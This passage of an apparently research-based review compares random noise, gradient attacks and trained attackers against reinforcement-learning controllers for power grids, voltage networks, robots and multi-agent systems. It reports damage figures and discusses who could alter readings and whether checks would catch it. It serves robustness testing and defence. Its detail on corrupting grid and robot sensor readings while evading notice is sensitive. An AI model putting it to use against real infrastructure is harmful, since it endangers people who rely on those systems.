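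| Controller and grid | No attack | Random line | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, 14 nodes | 813 | 343 | 160 |
| KAIST, part of a 118-node grid | 738 | 55 | 35 |
| PARL, part of a 118-node grid | 864 | 104 | 7 |

The numbers are steps before a blackout, and KAIST and PARL are the competition entries. Random cuts reduced the reward by more than 70 per cent in all three cases. Losing a line is a large physical change that the next random cut does not undo, so the effects do not average out as those of sensor noise do. The trained attacker still did more damage, although on the larger grid it shortened the KAIST controller's run by only 20 steps more than random cuts did.

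### Three perturbation agents on one grid

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested random, gradient-based and trained perturbations against the same controller. It manages congestion on a simulated 14-node grid, where it changes the network's connections to relieve overloaded lines. The researchers averaged their results over 35 episodes of up to 8,064 steps, or four weeks at five minutes per step. All three perturbation agents altered only the controller's readings:

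- The random agent starts a new error with a set probability at each step. It picks one reading and either sets it to zero, one time in five, or multiplies it by a random factor. An error lasts half an hour on average.
- The gradient agent estimates gradients from queries and runs a PGD version of the best-action attack at every step. It can change each reading by up to 10 per cent.
- The trained agent learns by reinforcement learning when to act and how. It can do nothing, replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, or take one FGSM step of up to 10 per cent towards an action of its choice.

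The controller kept more than 90 per cent of its normal reward and survival time against the gradient agent and the random agent, except when the random agent started an error at every step. Against the trained agent, its reward, survival time and reward per action all fell below 30 per cent of normal. The next table gives the other results, with the random agent's probability in brackets.

| Agent | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Similarity to the normal action | Drops in reward per 1,000 steps | Steps to the lowest point | Steps to recover | Reward gap per 1,000 steps |
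|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (20%) | 6.1 | 0.005 | 0.64 | 479 | 527 | 47 |
| Random (40%) | 14.8 | 0.005 | 0.80 | 436 | 481 | 146 |
| Random (60%) | 19.3 | 0.005 | 0.88 | 453 | 411 | 55 |
| Random (80%) | 26.6 | 0.004 | 0.84 | 480 | 393 | 111 |
| Random (100%) | 33.7 | 0.004 | 0.84 | 431 | 405 | 78 |
| Gradient | 1.7 | 0.240 | 0.62 | 476 | 467 | 10 |
| Trained | 53.4 | 0.025 | 0.38 | 424 | 518 | 109 |

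Similarity measures how much the new action has in common with the one it replaced. The reward gap is the area between the reward curves with and without perturbations.

The gradient agent changed fewer actions than even the mildest random agent, and its replacements were more like the original actions. Under the gradient agent, the controller also earned over 20 per cent more reward per action than normal, whereas random errors made it take many extra actions to earn the same reward.

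This reverses the usual order of noise and gradient attacks, but the perturbation budgets differ too much for a fair comparison. The random agent can erase a reading, while the gradient agent can change it by only 10 per cent. The trained agent can make both kinds of change and choose when to attack, so its results do not show how much of the damage came from learning. A fairer test would let the random agent draw from the trained agent's list of perturbations, or limit all three agents to changes of 10 per cent.

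The trained agent caused a smaller reward gap per 1,000 steps than two random agents did, probably because this measure covers only the time before the grid fails. Most of the loss came from the weeks of operation missed after the failure. The researchers also tracked how closely the grid resembled its undisturbed state. By this measure, the grid took 1,057 steps to recover after a disturbance by the trained agent, compared with 452 for the gradient agent and between 288 and 339 for the random agents.

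### When FGSM lowers the score and PGD causes the danger

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) compares FGSM with PGD on a simulated 123-node distribution network with 20 solar installations. A double DQN policy adjusts inverters, batteries and other devices once an hour. Both attacks are versions of the lowest-value attack, and they alter only the voltage readings, each by up to 0.1. The table covers 50 simulated days.

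| | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 |
| Voltage violations | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Average fall in the chosen action's Q-value | none | 0.93 | 1.88 |
| Readings moved by the full budget | none | 92% | 44% |

FGSM lowered the return more than PGD did, but PGD caused nearly twice as many violations. The return also includes penalties for power losses and for operating the devices, and FGSM may have increased those penalties more. Ranking the attacks by return alone would therefore understate the danger of PGD.

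The budget is large. The network operator allows voltage to deviate from its nominal value of 1 by up to 5 per cent. If the budget uses the same scale, a false reading can be wrong by twice that amount. The experiment included neither random noise nor a trained attacker, so it does not show how PGD compares with them.

Chung and Zhang also trained a policy against each attack. The policy trained on PGD had no violations under either attack. The one trained on FGSM had none under FGSM but 257 under PGD, so protection against the quicker attack again carried over only partly to the more thorough one.

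### Changing the commands instead of the readings

When an attacker alters only the commands, the controller can steer back once the machine drifts off course. In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained attackers to overcome this correction. They attacked PPO policies that steered two simulated robots, a simple point-like one and a car, towards a goal. The attacker added numbers to the commands and was rewarded for bringing the robot closer to a different goal. Its objective did not separately limit the size of these numbers.

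The researchers trained five attackers of each kind per robot and ran each for ten episodes of 1,000 steps. Some attackers received the victim's readings, its commands and the distance to the attacker's goal, while others received only the commands and the distance. Whenever the robot reached either goal, the simulator created a new pair of goals, which were at least 0.5 units apart in the tests below.

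| Robot | Attacker's information | Attacker's goals reached per episode | Victim's goals reached per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | Readings, commands, distance | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Point | Commands, distance | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Car | Readings, commands, distance | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Car | Commands, distance | 5.5 | 4.7 |

The attackers with less information did better. A fully informed attacker could always ignore the extra inputs, so those inputs probably made learning harder. On the point robot, only two of the five fully informed attackers learned to earn high rewards, compared with four of the five that had less information. A tester who trained only one attacker might easily have concluded that a vulnerable policy was safe.

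Car policies that often used the strongest possible command in either direction were harder to steer off course. Against observation attacks, by contrast, smooth policies resist better. Lee's team do not recommend such on-off control as a general defence because it wears out mechanical parts. Further training against a fixed attacker roughly halved the attacker's success, but the policies then reached fewer of their own goals when they were not under attack.

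### Controllers with safety limits

Some training methods separate the task reward from a safety cost, such as the number of steps spent above a speed limit, and keep that cost below a set level. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attacked controllers of this kind using only 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a similar environment in which to train. The attacker never queries the victim or sees its weights. It prepares three models:

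1. A dynamics model f predicts the next observation from the current one and an action.
2. A scoring model c gives low scores to observations from the recordings and high scores to those that the attacker's own learning policy produces.
3. That learning policy, π̂, serves as a stand-in for the victim.

At each step, the attacker runs 25 steps of PGD to maximise

c(f(o, π̂(o + δ))),

where o is the true observation and δ the perturbation. It looks for a false reading that would make the stand-in act in a way that leads somewhere unlike the safe recordings, and passes this reading to the real controller. The dynamics model keeps the true observation, for the same reason that the corrected lowest-value attack keeps the true state in its critic.

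The table gives the average safety cost per episode in four simulated tasks at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The cost is the number of steps spent outside a boundary in the Circle tasks, and outside a corridor or above a speed limit in the Run tasks. Episodes last up to 300 steps. Each result is the mean of 50 episodes for the recordings-only attack and of 20 episodes in the other columns.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | Recordings only | Same scoring method, victim's gradients |
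|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.7 | 39.1 | 96.8 | 100.7 |
| CarRun | 0.1 | 34.0 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| DroneCircle | 0.0 | 11.7 | 43.2 | 68.8 |
| DroneRun | 0.0 | 128.8 | 65.6 | 267.1 |

On DroneRun, noise caused violations on up to 43 per cent of the available steps and did about twice as much damage as the recordings-only attack. When the attack used the victim's own gradients, the cost rose to 267, so the scoring model was useful and the stand-in was probably what weakened the recordings-only attack.

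Across five tasks and three budgets, the attack beat random noise in 12 of 15 settings. In a wider test with more victims, it beat noise in only 19 of 33 settings when it used recordings of the victim, and in 25 of 33 when it used recordings of a different safe policy for the same task. Withholding recordings of the deployed controller would therefore give little protection if recordings of similar ones were available.

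Much of the harm did not show up in the task reward. In a simulated driving task, the reward under attack stayed within 4 per cent of normal while the average number of speeding steps rose from 0.01 to 11.93. The total number of violations can also understate the harm. On DroneCircle, stronger attacks caused more violations per step but ended so many episodes early that the total stopped rising.

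Defences gave mixed results. Training with uniform noise lowered the cost under attack on CarCircle from 96.8 to 71.9 but raised it on DroneRun from 65.6 to 259.2. One version of the smoothness penalty lowered those costs to 0.8 and 0.0, but it also reduced normal performance, and the reward on DroneRun fell by about half.

### A robot car on an indoor track

Fan and colleagues also tested a small robot car with a camera. Its perception software compresses each image into 128 numbers and adds the measured speed and turning rate. The attacker could change all 130 numbers by up to 0.1 each. A run lasted 300 steps or ended when the car left the track. They measured the share of steps with a speed or turning violation, also counting the steps lost after the car left the track.

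| Perturbation | Access to the victim | Runs that left the track | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Random noise | none | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| MAD on the stand-in | none | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
| Change in action probabilities, on the stand-in | none | 6 of 15 | 30.8% |
| Recordings-only attack | none | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Cost critic | critic | 3 of 10 | 22.5% |
| MAD | gradients | 5 of 5 | 83.9% |
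| Recordings-only objective | gradients | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |

This is the closest hardware comparison of noise and directed observation attacks among these studies. Five runs are too few to show that noise is safe, but the car also stayed on the track in nine more noise runs at twice the budget. A gradient attack at that higher budget drove it off in all nine runs. The fourteen noise runs without an exit suggest a true exit rate below about 20 per cent. The runs took place in four sessions over two days without alternating between attacks, so changes in the battery or lighting could have affected some differences, but they could hardly explain a gap this large.

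The successful attack is a gradient attack on learned models, whereas SA-RL trains a policy to produce perturbations. The experiment therefore supports the distinction between random and directed changes, but it does not compare gradient attacks with trained attackers. Fan's team names vision-language-action models, which turn images and written instructions into robot commands, as a possible next target.

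### Several controllers at once

When several machines work together, small errors that are harmless alone can be dangerous in combination. Suppose two vehicles drive side by side, one metre apart. If one drifts 0.6 metres towards the other, 0.4 metres remain, but if both do, they collide. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) describes an attack that uses such combinations.

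Their attacker alters the readings of a randomly chosen group of agents. It first uses a critic that estimates future safety cost to choose the group's most dangerous joint action, assuming the remaining agents respond in the way that most reduces the danger. It then searches for false readings, within the budget, that bring each agent's action close to its part of that joint action. This requires the policies, a critic and the full system state, which is much more than the recordings-only attacker needs.

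In simulated tests, the attack caused higher safety costs than existing observation attacks, while the agents' team reward stayed close to normal. Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the added cost. The limit grows in proportion to the budget and to the square of the number of altered agents. The actual added cost may be much lower than this limit.

### Who could change the readings, and would anyone notice?

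In a power grid, readings come from many devices over long communication links. Tjhay and colleagues consider these readings easier to alter than the controller's weights or the command links, because an operator can keep the weights in a secured system and restore them, and the command links follow stricter security standards. Chen and colleagues add that manufacturers often treat the inner workings of grid equipment as trade secrets, so an attacker is more likely to interfere with the equipment's inputs than its code.

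Their gradient attacks still require the attacker to query the controller many times at each step and replace the real readings before the controller acts. The recordings-only attack needs no queries, but the attacker must still read and overwrite the current observation at every step. On the robot car, this means controlling the perception software, since the researchers did not try to fool the camera itself. Tekgul and Marchal's objection to FGSM in Atari applies here too: someone with that much control may have simpler ways to cause a crash.

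Whether an attack is noticed depends on what the checks look for. Tjhay's trained agent can change a power flow reading to a very large number, which a range check would catch, although the researchers describe their deliberate attacks as designed to escape human notice. A check on physical consistency can catch smaller changes. For example, meters on three lines at a substation might read 40 and 35 megawatts flowing in and 75 flowing out. If an attacker raises the first two readings by 5 per cent and lowers the third by 5 per cent, the meters will show 7.5 megawatts more flowing in than out.

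Neither grid study tested its attacks against such a check. Chen's team assume that small perturbations will pass one. Tjhay's team take their 10 per cent limit from earlier work, according to which the standard method for reconciling grid measurements cannot detect changes up to that size. The limit may be realistic, but the reported damage is to a controller without such a check.

Averaging readings over time would not easily remove the smooth orientation errors in the ANYmal tests. The robot's estimate of its orientation was sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor, so an alarm set below that level would go off in normal use. A monitor that tracks only the task reward would miss the attacks on safety-limited controllers.

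A human dispatcher may also provide a check, because Tjhay and colleagues intend the controller to recommend actions and the dispatcher to decide whether to take them. A false reading would then have to mislead the dispatcher as well, or lead the controller to give advice that looked reasonable. In their simulation, however, the controller acted directly.

### Testing for failures without expecting an attacker

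Engineers can use trained attackers to search for rare accidents. Suppose a robot falls only if ten successive pushes all come from one particular quarter of the compass. Independent random pushes would produce that sequence about once in a million attempts, but an attacker rewarded for each increase in tilt can learn it step by step. The sequence could still occur in use because real disturbances are often correlated. A slope, for example, can push a robot the same way for several seconds.

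Shi and colleagues therefore limited their attacks to disturbances that a robot might meet in the field. They also lowered the permitted force until the attacker failed, and engineers can use that limit to compare controllers. However, a better attacker might succeed with less force. The limit also doesn't measure how often the dangerous sequence of disturbances occurs, so a controller with a weakness that almost never arises may have fewer accidents than one that fails under common disturbances.

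Regulation is another reason for such tests. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, including against inputs designed to cause mistakes, but does not set out detailed methods for measuring robustness. Tjhay and colleagues developed their measures for this reason. In their framework, random errors represent broken sensors, while the gradient method and trained attackers represent deliberate manipulation.

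One trained attacker rarely finds every weakness, since each training run tends to settle on a single strategy. Shi's team showed this with a controller that had been trained only against pushes from roughly the front or back. The first attacker made the robot fall by pushing it to the left. After the team trained the controller against that attack, a second attacker succeeded by pushing it to the right.
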